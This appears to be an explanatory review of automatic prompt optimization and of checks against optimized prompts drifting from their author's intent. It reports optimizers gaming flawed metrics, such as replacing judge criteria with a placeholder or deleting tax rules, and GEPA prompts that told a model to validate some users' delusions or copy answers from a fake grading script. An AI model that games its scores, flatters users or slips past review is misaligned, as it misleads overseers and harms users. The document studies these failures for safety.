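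A limit on wording can't use the bound at all, because it doesn't limit the divergence.

Wahi then gives a counterexample to the idea that a nearer behavior is always harder to exploit. A model produces three kinds of answer equally often. All three are worthless, but the metric gives the second kind a full point. The metric therefore overrates this model by 0.33. Now consider two changes:

- The first kind of answer rises to 70 percent and the others fall to 15 percent each. The KL divergence is 0.280, and the overrating falls to 0.15.
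- The second kind rises to 40 percent and the third falls to about 27 percent. The KL divergence is only 0.013, but the overrating rises to 0.40.

The smaller move exploits the flaw more because it goes in the wrong direction. True quality never changes in this example.

Another of Wahi's calculations does include a loss of quality. It has five kinds of answer and two flawed metrics. The search can shift probabilities in only one fixed pattern and by a limited amount, as a stand-in for a limited prompt. The last column follows from Wahi's figures:

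| Where the metric is most wrong | Metric score | True quality | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overrates two rare kinds of poor answer | 0.30 → 0.79 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 1.22 |
| It overrates a common kind of worthless answer | 0.75 → 0.87 | 0.31 → 0.04 | 0.44 |

With the first metric, the limit helps. A method that draws samples and keeps the highest-scoring one at first reaches a true quality of 0.68. As the number of samples grows, it settles on the rarest and most overrated answer, and quality falls to about 0.10. The limited search can't move far enough to do this. With the second metric, half of the initial answers are already of the worthless kind, and a modest shift raises their share to 92 percent. The harmful move is about a third as long as the helpful one.

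These calculations use invented probabilities, so they can't show how often real metrics have either flaw. But they do show where the argument for small steps is weak. A distance limit protects an author if her metric mainly mis-scores answers that are rare under the seed prompt, but it does little if the metric already mis-scores common ones.

An author can partly tell which situation she is in by reading a sample of the seed prompt's answers alongside their scores, but only if the sample includes questions that would expose a problem. The shop's author would find nothing wrong in her 400 old questions, because the policy answers all of them.

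### Small steps that add up

Many limits apply to each step separately. Under PrefPO-Minimal, the optimizer is asked for minimal changes to the current prompt, and Zhou and colleagues merge each new prompt with the one before it. Wahi points out that limiting the change in each round doesn't limit the total change. An optimizer allowed to add or change five words per round could replace all 45 words of the shop's prompt in nine rounds.

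The edit distance between the first and last prompts can't exceed the sum of the distances at each step, but the KL divergence can exceed the sum of its steps. Suppose the assistant's chance of inventing a refund rule in answer to gift-card questions rises by 10 percentage points per round, from 10 percent to 70. On those questions, each of the six steps has a divergence below 0.05, and they sum to 0.16. The divergence between the last prompt and the first is 1.03, more than six times that sum.

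The remedy is to measure each new prompt's distance from the seed prompt. POaaS compares each edit with the original query, and Sem-DPO compares each chosen prompt with the user's request. However, a fixed reference also keeps the prompt close to the seed's mistakes. An author could update the reference whenever she approves a new version, but the limit would then depend on how carefully she reviews each one.

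### Choosing the threshold

A distance limit needs a threshold, and none of these methods derives one from the harm an edit could do. *POaaS* lists its hand-set thresholds as a limitation. Mohamed and colleagues tuned α by hand, and they recommend 4 when meaning matters most and 8 when some loss of meaning is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues write that weaker embedding models need carefully recalibrated thresholds, so a threshold that works with one model may fail with another.

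A threshold also means different things for prompts of different lengths. A normalized edit distance of 0.10 allows about 5 changed words in a 50-word prompt and 50 in a 500-word prompt, which is enough to reverse dozens of instructions. A fixed word limit would avoid this but leave little room to improve a long prompt. Relative limits can also be too strict for short seeds. For example, a length cap of 2.4 would have ruled out GEPA's page of advice.

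To choose a limit based on evidence, the shop's author could run the optimizer with several limits and check the winning prompts for citations, length and "not covered" replies. She could then pick the loosest limit under which these still hold. Wahi similarly recommends recording the total change since the start and measuring changes in behavior on a separate set of inputs. But once the shop's author has those checks, she can also use them to reject bad prompts, however near or far they are from the seed.

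## The case for held-out checks on behavior

On this view, the author should judge a new prompt by how the task model behaves under it. The author compares the model's answers one by one with those from the seed prompt, and rejects the new prompt if it breaks something that used to work. The optimizer can rewrite any part of the prompt, because the checks apply only to the task model's behavior.

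A gate is a rule that rejects a candidate prompt, or scores it zero, if the prompt fails a check. Extra correct answers can't make up for the failure, as they can when a requirement is one weighted term in the target metric. The check can also use questions that weren't used in the search, including ones that the shop's policy doesn't cover.

Authors who freeze text need such checks too, and Acharya and colleagues recommend a behavioral audit of frozen blocks.

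### Rules, probes and solved items

The shop's author can write some checks in a few lines of code, such as counting the words in each answer, searching for a paragraph number, and testing whether the reply to an uncovered question is "not covered". These checks take almost no compute and always give the same result for the same output.

Many requirements can't be reduced to a rule, though. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested prompts on writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. Their code handled 32 of the 83 types of constraint in the benchmarks it was written for, so they used only items with those 32 types. For a task that involved hiding personal details in a query, they counted the details that remained word for word, which misses any that the model paraphrased.

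A requirement that rarely applies needs probe items, which are questions written to trigger it. Suppose one customer in a hundred mentions legal action. A random sample of 200 questions contains two such customers on average, but has a 13 percent chance of containing none. The author could instead write 30 messages herself, including a polite threat to sue and a mention of small claims court. She should add some near misses, such as a question about the legal warranty on a kettle, because otherwise a prompt that hands every conversation to a colleague would score perfectly. Even then, a prompt that mishandles one legal threat in twenty has a 21 percent chance of passing all 30 probes.

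The author can also test the new prompt on questions that the seed prompt already answers correctly. These questions need no new labels, and if the new prompt gets many of them wrong, it has broken something, even if nobody can say which requirement it violates.

### Gates during and after the search

A selection gate runs once the search has finished. The author checks the finalists, discards those that fail, and deploys the best of the rest, or the seed prompt if none remain. Checking five finalists on 200 items takes only 1,000 runs of the task model. But the search may have used its whole run budget on prompts that fail. Once "Always give a definite answer" is in the shop's leading prompt, most later versions will inherit it, and there may be no good finalists to choose from.

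A gate inside the search tests every new version before the optimizer can build on it. The gate would remove the harmful sentence in the round that introduced it. This requires more computation, since 50 versions would take 10,000 runs.

Several optimizers check each update before accepting it, but they test only the target metric. GRACE, the optimizer in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), and SAPO, from Kulin and colleagues, both reject any update that fails to improve performance. Either would accept an edit that fixes ten answers and breaks eight others.

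A strict gate can also reject a version that would have led to a better one. Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer, RFDPO, has no gate and builds on each new version even if it scores worse. In most of the runs, it returned whichever version did best on the validation questions. In one run, on deciding whether courtroom evidence is hearsay, validation accuracy fell from 68 to 44 percent in the first round, then rose to 72 and 80. A gate would have rejected the version that scored 44. It is doubtful that keeping it helped, because the final prompt did slightly worse than the seed on the test questions (69.4 percent compared with 71.4).

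A prompt version that fails validation can still contain something useful, which an optimizer loses if it discards the whole version. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that optimized a prompt for command-line tasks. One version combined three changes and looked promising on the training tasks, but its validation score fell 3 points. The agent traced the drop to a narrower search command that missed some files. It restored the previous text and added only one sentence from the failed version, about formatting, and the score rose from 63.6 to 71.2 percent.

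Gates need some tolerance for noise. If one answer in a hundred gets worse by chance, a harmless prompt has an 87 percent chance of doing worse on at least one of 200 items. When Han and Kim tried a gate that allowed no net regression on any requirement, it rejected even the seed prompt in three runs. The shop's author could run her seed prompt several times and count a question as solved only if every answer is correct. She could then run it once more to estimate how many failures to expect from chance alone.

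### How HAPO measures retention

*Learning from Prompt itself* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer called HAPO that includes a check on already-solved items. The paper uses "prompt drift" to mean that a new prompt fixes old failures but fails on items the previous prompt got right. This is narrower than drift from intent but easy to measure.

HAPO splits the prompt into short units and estimates how much each one contributes to errors by masking it and running the task model again. It then tries edits to the four most promising units and favors those that raise accuracy on a development set. After each round, it calculates

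$$\text{Retention}(t) = \frac{|S_{t-1} \setminus F_t|}{|S_{t-1}|}, \qquad \text{Drift}(t) = 1 - \text{Retention}(t)$$

Sₜ₋₁ is the set of items the previous prompt solved, and Fₜ is the set of those items the new prompt gets wrong. If the previous prompt solved 120 items and 9 of them now fail, retention is 111/120, or 92.5 percent, and drift is 7.5 percent. Newly solved items don't enter the formula, so drift stays at 7.5 percent even if the new prompt also solves 30 items the previous one missed.

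The search stops when drift exceeds 10 percent, which in this example would take 13 failures. It also stops after 20 rounds, or after three rounds in a row without a gain of more than 0.5 percent. In another passage, the drift limit takes effect only after several rounds above it. Stopping the search is a weaker safeguard than rejecting the prompt that exceeded the limit, because the published algorithm picks its final prompt by development accuracy and could still choose that one.

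The 10 percent limit is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues ran the task models at a temperature of 1, so answers vary from run to run. If a model answers each question correctly 90 percent of the time, running the same prompt twice gives an average drift of 10 percent. The searches also used only 3 percent of each task's items. For most tasks in BBH, one of the benchmarks, that is seven or eight of 250 questions, so a single broken item would exceed the limit.

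Retention compares each prompt with the one before it, so losses can add up, as they can under a distance limit on each step. HAPO's searches averaged 6.7 rounds. If each of seven rounds broke 7.5 percent of the originally solved items that were still solved, and none recovered, only 58 percent would be left, even though no round came near the limit. The remedy is again to compare every version with the seed, here by checking it against a fixed list of the items the seed solved.

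Any gap in the metric is also a gap in the formula. In a published example, HAPO optimized a prompt for counting pieces of text in a picture. The third version was "Output the exact number as a numeral without any additional explanation." The seventh drops the request for a numeral and instructs the model to match "one of the specified target options" and stay in line with "the scoring rules". Its sample answer lists "2", "two" and "twice". The average grade rose from 28.83 to 67.89. If the grader accepts "twice", the formula counts an answer that changes from "2" to "twice" as retained.

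The shop's author could apply the same formula to any requirement she can check. In the earlier example, 30 of the 170 answers with a citation lost it, so citation retention is 82 percent.

HAPO scored higher than two simple prompts and up to four other optimizers in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Gemini on BBH, where TextGrad and another method did slightly better. On average, HAPO's prompts scored 13.3 points higher than a plain instruction to think step by step. These results don't show that the drift limit helped, because Chen and colleagues report no drift values and no runs without the limit. Their ablations test the proposer's instructions and the form of the input.

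### Counting recoveries and regressions

Mitra and Mahmud publish item-by-item results. Their method is similar to net regression, but it counts correct answers instead of met requirements. A wrong answer that becomes correct is a recovery, and a correct answer that becomes wrong is a regression. They also report churn, the sum of recoveries and regressions. A revision that fixes ten answers and breaks eight has a churn of 18 but a net gain of only 2.

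In their main experiments, GPT-5 revised prompts for two smaller models in at most three rounds. The table compares the seed prompt with the returned prompt on test questions not used in the search. The last column, calculated from their figures, is HAPO's drift over the whole run.

| Task | Task model | Solved by the seed | Recoveries | Regressions | Share of solved items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
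| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 35 of 49 | 8 | 9 | 26% |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 35 of 49 | 7 | 6 | 17% |
| Competition math | GPT-4.1 Mini | 16 of 30 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Writing constraints | GPT-4.1 Mini | 18 of 42 | 12 | 2 | 11% |
| Hiding personal details | GPT-4.1 Mini | 17 of 38 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o-mini | 296 of 393 | 31 | 23 | 8% |

On the 49 hearsay questions, accuracy changed by only one item with each model, but 13 outcomes changed with one model and 17 with the other. Six of the nine combinations of task and model lost more than 10 percent of the items that the seed prompt had solved. On the task of hiding personal details, the larger model lost none of those items, so improvement doesn't have to come with regressions.

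Some of these changes in outcome are noise. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the writing tasks, 1 of 42 outcomes differed. With an edited prompt, 10 differed, although that run started from a different seed prompt. The samples are small, and each configuration had only one run.

From the second round on, RFDPO also gives its proposer these transitions (the items that its last edit repaired or broke), along with the new wrong answers and the earlier text of each section it changed. RFDPO instructs the proposer to work out which edit caused which change, keep the helpful edits, and revert or repair the others.

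To test whether this feedback matters, Mitra and Mahmud ran the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini five times with the report and five times without it. All ten runs started from the same first-round prompt and ran for two more rounds. An average of 3.1 of the 25 training items changed outcome per round with the report, compared with 5.2 without it (p = 0.024). The net gain was about the same, at 0.3 items per round with the report and 0.2 without it.

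Mitra and Mahmud rightly call this result exploratory. They compared eight measures without correcting for multiple comparisons. The runs with the report also had extra instructions, including one not to change wording that the evidence didn't implicate, and these may have reduced churn by themselves. On the test questions, the two groups didn't clearly differ in churn, and accuracy fell by more than 5 points in both.

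### Why a check weakens once the search selects on it

A check gives a fair estimate of a prompt's behavior only if its result didn't influence the choice of that prompt. If the shop has ten probes for the "not covered" rule, and every candidate prompt breaks the rule on 20 percent of such questions, each candidate has an 11 percent chance of passing all ten probes by luck. If the search tries 20 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent. That candidate gets through the gate but still breaks the rule on one in five such questions from customers.

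Feedback can do more damage than luck. If the proposer reads a failed probe about gift cards, it may add "If the customer asks to cash out a gift card, say 'not covered'." The prompt then passes the probe, but the model may still invent a rule about price matching. Mitra and Mahmud measured an extreme case with an earlier version of their optimizer. When they withheld the 64 test questions, accuracy on them rose from 68.8 to 73.4 percent. When they gave the optimizer the same questions as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3 percent.

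In the main experiments, the proposer could read the validation items but not the test items. Among the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 on the test items. Without the exam questions, the gains were 15.0 and 8.9 points. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but it was smaller than the validation scores indicated.

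One response is to draw fresh items in every round. Acharya and colleagues calculate how many this would take. They consider a pool of W prompts, with k new versions of each, and want the probability that the pool's best true score falls by more than ε in one round to be at most δ. It is enough to score each prompt on

$$n \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{W(1+k)}{\delta}$$

items. The constant c is 1 if every prompt has its own sample and 2 if they share one. With four prompts, three new versions of each and a 5 percent risk, the logarithm is ln(320), or 5.77. Guarding against a 20-point fall therefore takes at least 5.77/0.04, or 145 fresh items per prompt in every round. A shared sample needs twice as many. For a 5-point fall the number is about 2,300, and for a 1-point fall about 58,000. A gate on citations faces the same arithmetic, because the formula applies to any check that scores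 each item between 0 and 1 and takes the average.

This is a worst-case calculation, so smaller samples may often be enough. But the calculated sample sizes are far larger than most authors can collect. SPLICE's training batches had 10, 64 or 216 items, which is why it keeps a prompt's first score instead of testing the prompt again. A prompt that first scored too high by luck keeps that score.

Reusing the same items in every round creates another problem. If an author fixes a list of m prompts in advance and scores them all on the same n items, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

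$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 200 items and a 5 percent risk, the margin is 9.6 points for one prompt and 14.4 points for a hundred. The increase is modest because m appears inside a logarithm.

In a real search, the list of prompts isn't fixed in advance. Which prompts the proposer rewrites depends on their scores, so luck in one round affects which prompts exist in the next. For a valid margin, m has to count every prompt the search could have reached, whether or not it did, and that number grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

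On SST-5, a task of rating the sentiment of movie reviews on a five-level scale, Acharya and colleagues calculate that the margin would be 10.3 points if the candidates had been fixed in advance. Under the adaptive search, it is above 24 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, reducing it to 10.3 points would take more than five times as many validation items. The true error is probably much smaller than 24 points, since the calculation allows for the worst possible search. Acharya and colleagues describe their bound as correct but uninformative at this scale and leave a tighter one as an open problem.

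### Keeping a final set untouched

The practical answer is to set some items aside until the search is over and the author has chosen one prompt. Because those items played no part in the choice, the score on them needs no correction for the number of candidates the search tried. The margin for 200 items is again 9.6 points. Acharya and colleagues note that reusing validation items can lead the search to a worse prompt than its score suggests, but can't inflate the final test score.

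The shop's author can use her training, validation and test sets to check behavior, and the validation set for any gate inside the search. Each set should contain ordinary questions and probes for every requirement, and the probes should describe different situations from set to set. If the probes in all three sets are about gift cards, a prompt with a special rule for gift cards will pass them all.

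She can use the test set only once. Suppose she reruns the optimizer after each failure until a prompt passes. If each bad prompt has a 10 percent chance of passing, she has a 41 percent chance of accepting one within five attempts. After a failure, she should move the used items into one of the other sets and collect new test items.

A passing result also applies only to the task model that was tested. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner of updates to hosted models used for detecting toxic comments. Across those updates, 10.9 percent of predictions changed from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, some correct predictions became wrong in 87.9 percent of cases. The author should repeat her checks when the provider updates the model, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

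### Requirements without tests and questions nobody sampled

A behavioral check, like a metric, exists only if somebody thinks of it. Suppose the seed prompt makes the assistant reply in the customer's language, though nobody asked for this and all the test questions are in English. If the optimizer adds a template for English replies, Spanish-speaking customers may start getting answers they can't read, while every score stays the same. Keeping a list of solved items helps protect an unwritten requirement only when breaking that requirement causes an answer in the sample to be marked wrong.

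Rare failures are also hard to rule out by sampling. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce no violation, the true rate could still be 1 percent, since a prompt with that rate has a 5 percent chance of a clean result. In a shop with 10,000 conversations a month, that would be 100 bad answers. This calculation holds only if future customers ask the same kinds of questions as past ones. If the shop starts selling phone contracts, its old questions won't cover canceling one, so a perfect score on them doesn't show how the assistant will reply to customers who want to cancel.

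## The case for human review of evolved prompts

The main argument for human review is that people can often recognize a bad change when they see it, whereas a metric or test set covers only what its author thought of in advance. Someone who reads the support assistant's answers can object to an invented refund rule or an English reply to a Spanish customer, even if nobody wrote a test for it. Reviewers can also recognize good changes. Correcting the misspelled iris species counts as drift under any measure that compares the new prompt with the seed, but a botanist would immediately approve it.

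Prompts suit human review because they are text. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi contrasts them with a model's weights, which are hard to interpret even for someone who has them. A team can keep every version of a prompt, compare any two, and restore an older one.

Comparing versions of a prompt can expose failures that don't show up in the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One version replaced all the scoring criteria with the placeholder "[...Core Rubrics...]". The model then wrote prose without any ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings than the model's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92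 and the optimizer selected that version. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the failure, which is hard to reconcile with a tally of changes stopped by automatic checks that also includes this incident. Anyone who had compared the two prompts would have noticed that the criteria were missing.

A reviewer's question can also uncover a fault in the metric. In another of Wahi's cases, a data error labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The model correctly flagged the contract, the metric scored this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A lawyer who saw that deletion would probably have asked why, and the answer would have exposed the wrong label.

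### What a workable review includes

Suppose the shop's optimizer returns the rewritten prompt from the earlier example, and the author receives a list of its main changes with the reason for each and some results from test questions:

| Change | Reason given | Answers before and after | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "check the payment method first" | The model gave the wrong refund period for 11 cash purchases | 10 of the 11 are now right | Accept, if the policy does work that way |
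| Adds "Always give a definite answer" | The model said "not covered" when the policy answered indirectly | A gift-card question now gets an invented rule | Refuse |
| "Cite the paragraph" gains "where helpful" | None | Citations fall from 85 to 76 percent | Refuse |
| Deletes the 60-word limit | None | Average length rises from 48 to 90 words | Refuse |
| Adds an opening summary | None | Nearly every answer has one | Refuse |

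A reviewer needs to compare the prompt texts to see what to ask about, then read the answers to see whether the differences matter. Wahi treats reviewing a change to a prompt and reviewing the resulting outputs as separate assessments, and warns that the first can't replace the second.

The reasons given for edits need care, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any edit it has made. Wahi's system therefore uses one model to diagnose the cause of failed cases, without proposing any prompt text, and another to draft the edit from that diagnosis. For the shop, a useful reason would point to particular wrong answers that the author can open and read. NVIDIA's toolkit gives reviewers no reasons. When a process normally supplies reasons, an edit without one was probably not prompted by a failure, so rejecting it probably does little harm.

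Reading some answers before reading the prompt also helps a reviewer judge the prompt by what it produces rather than by its stated aims. Singhal and colleagues hide the prompts from PrefPO's comparison model for this reason. The shop's author could do the same by reading pairs of answers in random order, without knowing which prompt produced which, and choosing the one she would rather send.

If the reviewer has the authority to refuse, the old prompt stays in use until she approves a new one. This also means accepting a lower score. In the earlier example, the score was 76 without "Always give a definite answer" and 83 with it. If her manager has already announced the 83, she isn't really free to refuse.

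A reviewer who accepts some edits and rejects others may end up with a prompt that the optimizer never ran. She has to repeat the tests on it, since an accepted sentence may have worked only alongside a rejected one. She should compare it with both the seed prompt and the last approved version, since small edits add up.

Rolling back to an earlier version is a useful last resort, but somebody has to notice the problem first. By then the assistant may have promised refunds that the shop doesn't owe.

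### Why the reasons need recording

People who edit prompts by hand seldom record their reasons. Singhal and colleagues cite a finding that practitioners failed to document 78 percent of prompt changes. The figure appears to come from *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), which Singhal and colleagues don't cite for it. That study collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source software projects. Of the 931 messages that developers had attached to these changes, 204 (21.9 percent) mentioned the prompt and 78.1 percent didn't.

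Of those 204 messages, 142 were vague, with wording like "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". Only 62, or about 7 percent of all the messages, contained any specific information about the change. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the language model that picked out the relevant messages may have missed some, and developers may have explained their edits elsewhere, such as in a discussion thread.

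People made these edits, so they don't show how well optimizers document theirs. Documentation is easier for an optimizer, since software can automatically record every edit, the failures that prompted it, and the scores before and after. Wahi's system keeps such a record for each round. The shop's author would have to add why she accepted or refused an edit, because a later reviewer will need her reasons if the optimizer proposes it again.

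### Where current tools put the reviewer

The safest arrangement for an author who forgets to review is one that leaves her original prompt unchanged until she does. *pk pi hermes evolve*, an open-source extension for the pi agent, works this way. The user picks a file of instructions, and the extension writes new versions and tests them on synthetic tasks, tasks drawn from past sessions, or both. A language-model judge scores the versions. The extension then saves a report and the candidate files in a separate folder and never overwrites the original automatically. The documentation calls the judge's result a proxy score, so a reviewer should probably give more weight to the candidates' actual outputs.

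The extension follows the design of Hermes, in which new versions go through evaluation and guardrails before human review. Hermes Agent is an open-source agent from Nous Research that keeps reusable instructions in files called skills, and a companion project optimizes these skills with GEPA and DSPy. The design has seen little use so far. According to theorydelta (2026), a third-party guide, the companion project had shipped only the first of five planned phases by the end of May 2026, with system prompt optimization planned for a later phase, and had received no updates since March 29.

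Hermes Agent gives people a smaller role. Security Boulevard's *8 Self-Evolving Skills Hermes Agent Writes on Its Own* (2026) describes how the agent creates, patches and deletes its own skills. A weekly cleanup program archives skills that have gone unused for 90 days, except those that came with the software or that users installed from its hub. This exception protects human-written skills but does nothing about a bad skill that the agent wrote for itself, which can affect the agent's behavior just as much.

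A review step can also fail because of ordinary software bugs. When Hermes Agent's guard can't settle whether a new skill is safe, it should return "ask", which leaves the decision to the user. theorydelta reports an open bug that turns "ask" into a refusal, so the skill disappears without the user's review. Refusing a skill by mistake is safer than approving one by mistake, but the bug still removes the human judgment that the step was meant to obtain.

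Wahi's production system applies edits without requiring a person to approve each one. A language model reviews each edit's text, automatic checks can reject edits the model approved, and the system undoes any edit that lowers the pass rate on the training cases. People can read the resulting prompt and the record of rounds afterwards. This takes less work than approving edits in advance, but the two incidents above show that an optimizer can make serious changes while its score rises.

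### How much the text reveals

A prompt optimizer has to write an exploit into the prompt, whereas an exploit that a model learns through reinforcement learning has no readable form. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested how clearly optimized prompts state their exploits by running GEPA on three tasks whose scores deliberately rewarded bad behavior.

In one task, simulated users described false or speculative beliefs. The score rewarded the model for agreeing with users who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with skeptical ones. GEPA's prompt divided users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and instructed the model to debunk the suspicions of the first and validate those of the second. Across the three tasks, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation also described the exploit in their text. Models trained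 with reinforcement learning to a similar rate of exploitation mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

When Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to remove the offending passages, the optimized score generally fell, the true score rose and exploitation became less common. They expect that a person could do this too, since each run produces a single prompt to inspect, but they have not shown this.

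Biddulph and Carroll describe gaps in the approach. In a few cases, the main description of the exploit was gone, but a harmless-looking remnant still caused some of the exploitative behavior. One prompt told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make it validate users' delusions. Another began "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model then more often copied a wrong answer from a fake script in the question. They think a careful reader could notice such oddities. That seems plausible for the "logic engine" sentence, but the advice about vocabulary looks like ordinary style guidance.

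An optimizer also doesn't have to describe an exploit that the model already uses. One task asked the model to build chains of related words and criticize its own work, and a grader that read the criticism might reject the chain. In an early version, the model often left out the criticism even before optimization, so the optimizer didn't have to mention the trick in the prompt.

Drift from intent can be harder to read than these exploits, because it is often an omission. Nothing in the shop's new prompt refers to the missing word limit, so only a comparison with the seed reveals it. (And even a comparison shows nothing if a sentence survives but loses its effect.)

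A prompt can also keep every stated requirement and still perform badly. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for additions that would make a model fail. The additions, such as trivia, could not contradict the task, and the prompt still had to contain everything needed to solve it. On 30 competition math problems, with five attempts at each, the resulting prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 76 to 10 percent, even though it kept the task description and the rule about the answer format. A reviewer who checked only whether the prompt still stated the task correctly would have approved it, though a reviewer might well ask what the trivia was for. Because this search aimed for failure, it doesn't show that normal optimization produces such prompts.

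### Whether people can predict what an edit will do

Human review of prompts is more useful if reviewers can tell from an edit how the model's behavior will change. There is very little direct evidence on whether they can. Tafreshipour and colleagues looked at 101 projects whose developers had described a prompt change, and tried to run the prompt before and after it. Only seven projects had usable test cases or example inputs. In four of the seven, the output changed as the developer intended. In two, it didn't change, even though one of the edits had added worked examples. In the last, the new output contained material that the edit hadn't asked for.

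Tafreshipour and colleagues conclude that developers can't reliably predict the effects of their edits, but seven projects are too few to support much of a conclusion. Four successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. The developers also hadn't made formal predictions, and the edits date from August 2024 or earlier, so the models were older.

Wahi's record supports the same conclusion. In about fifty rounds of optimization, the system reversed six edits because the pass rate had dropped, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. A language model had reviewed and approved the text of each edit before the system applied it. A person who knows the field might have done better, but the edits were small and readable, and approval still didn't prevent the failures. This is a good reason to show the reviewer sample answers too, but she should still read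 the text, because that is how she would find the placeholder or the deleted tax rules.

### Whether reviewers agree with one another

Singhal and colleagues had 16 researchers and engineers at their company, Distyl, rate prompts that PrefPO and TextGrad had produced for ten writing tasks. Each person rated three or four prompts, and each prompt received three ratings. The raters saw the criteria for the task but didn't know which optimizer had produced the prompt. They scored each prompt from 0 to 2 on readability, on stating requirements at the right level of detail, and on how easily someone could find and fix a fault.

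They agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

The study's alpha was 0.17, meaning the raters disagreed 83 percent as much as they would by chance. If the shop had one such person rate a prompt, the rating would depend heavily on who that person was.

The correlation between the human ratings and those of a language-model judge was also modest, at 0.36 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When raters disagree this much, nothing can correlate closely with their individual ratings. A standard correction for unreliable measurements puts the ceiling at roughly 0.39, so the low correlation isn't strong evidence against the judge. On average, people and the judge both rated PrefPO's prompts higher than TextGrad's. People gave them 3.53 and 2.60 points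 out of 6, respectively, and the judge gave 3.77 and 2.77.

None of the three ratings measured fidelity to the author's intent. A well-organized prompt that no longer asks for citations could score 6 out of 6. The low agreement therefore doesn't show that people would disagree on the narrower question of whether a prompt has kept a requirement. The raters had no training and were told to expect about 10 to 15 minutes of work. The annotators who judged whether rewritten dialogue had kept its meaning agreed much more closely (0.608), although those texts were much shorter than a typical prompt.

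The shop could reduce the problem by replacing general ratings with specific questions, such as "Does this version still require a citation in every answer?" It could also ask two people to answer the questions separately and discuss any answers that differ.

### Long prompts and approval by habit

Optimized prompts can be tiring to read. In PrefPO's writing tasks, TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals. At that rate, the shop's 45-word prompt would grow to about 660 words. Comparing the two versions line by line helps little when nearly every line is new. Contradictions also become harder to find, because a 6-sentence prompt has 15 pairs of sentences that might conflict, while a 44-sentence prompt has 946.

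More edits also give the author more chances to miss a harmful one. If a prompt has five harmful edits and she has an 80 percent chance of spotting each, independently of the others, she has only a 33 percent chance of catching them all.

One reply is to produce less text, for example by asking the proposer for minimal changes, as PrefPO-Minimal does. Wahi's system limits the number of edits and new examples per round, although a single edit can still replace a large block. Biddulph and Carroll wrote a program that deletes the parts of an optimized prompt that don't contribute to the score. Running it on the shop's whole prompt would be dangerous, because it could delete the citation rule, which doesn't contribute to the score. The author could safely run such a program on only the sentences that the optimizer added.

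Reading only the clauses that changed would save a reviewer a lot of time, but she would miss conflicts with text that stayed the same. In one of the projects that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied, a developer edited an instruction about how many lines of code to write at a time, lowering the number from 400 to 150, but the prompt still ended with "Generate the next 400 lines".

A language model can search for such conflicts, but someone has to check its warnings. Tafreshipour and colleagues had a model flag changes that might have made a prompt inconsistent. It flagged 205, and two of the researchers confirmed 15 of them, or about one in 14. The study doesn't report how many conflicts the model missed. Checking 14 warnings to find one real problem may be acceptable for a prompt that serves thousands of customers, but a busy reviewer could also learn to dismiss the warnings.

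She can also save effort by reading only the answers whose results flipped under some check. In the earlier example, that reduces 200 answers to 42 for the citation rule. But an answer can get worse without any result flipping, so she should also read a random sample of the rest. A random sample quickly reveals common changes that nobody anticipated, such as 95 percent of answers opening with a summary. It is likely to miss rare changes, so she still needs probe items for those.

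In Wahi's system, the proposer sees the objections to its earlier drafts as it revises, and Wahi warns that this can lead it to write for the grader instead of the task. The same could happen with a human reviewer. If the author objects to "Always give a definite answer", the next version might contain "Resolve the customer's question whenever possible", which is gentler but could have a similar effect. Wahi's system allows three attempts and then restores the last good prompt. The shop could adopt the same rule and test the final version on gift-card questions that the proposer hasn't seen.

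After approving 49 harmless updates, a reviewer will probably look less closely at the fiftieth. To test her attention, she can have a colleague occasionally add a bad edit to the list, with a safeguard that keeps it from ever reaching customers, and count how many she catches. She needs many such tests to be confident in the result, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still be missing about one in four bad edits in general.

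## Whether optimizers break requirements they are not scored on

Frozen text, distance limits, held-out checks and human review all take effort, and some lower the score. Prompt authors have little reason to use them if optimizers normally preserve requirements they are not scored on. Han and Kim tested this directly. Their first results look alarming, though most of the damage came from a single cause that had little to do with the requirements that seemed to be broken.

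### How the study worked

Han and Kim ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three tasks. In HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, the task model answers questions from a supplied text. In IFEval, it follows writing instructions that a program can check. Each optimizer ran three times per task on the target metric alone and three more times with a gate, for 54 runs. The task model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the proposer was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

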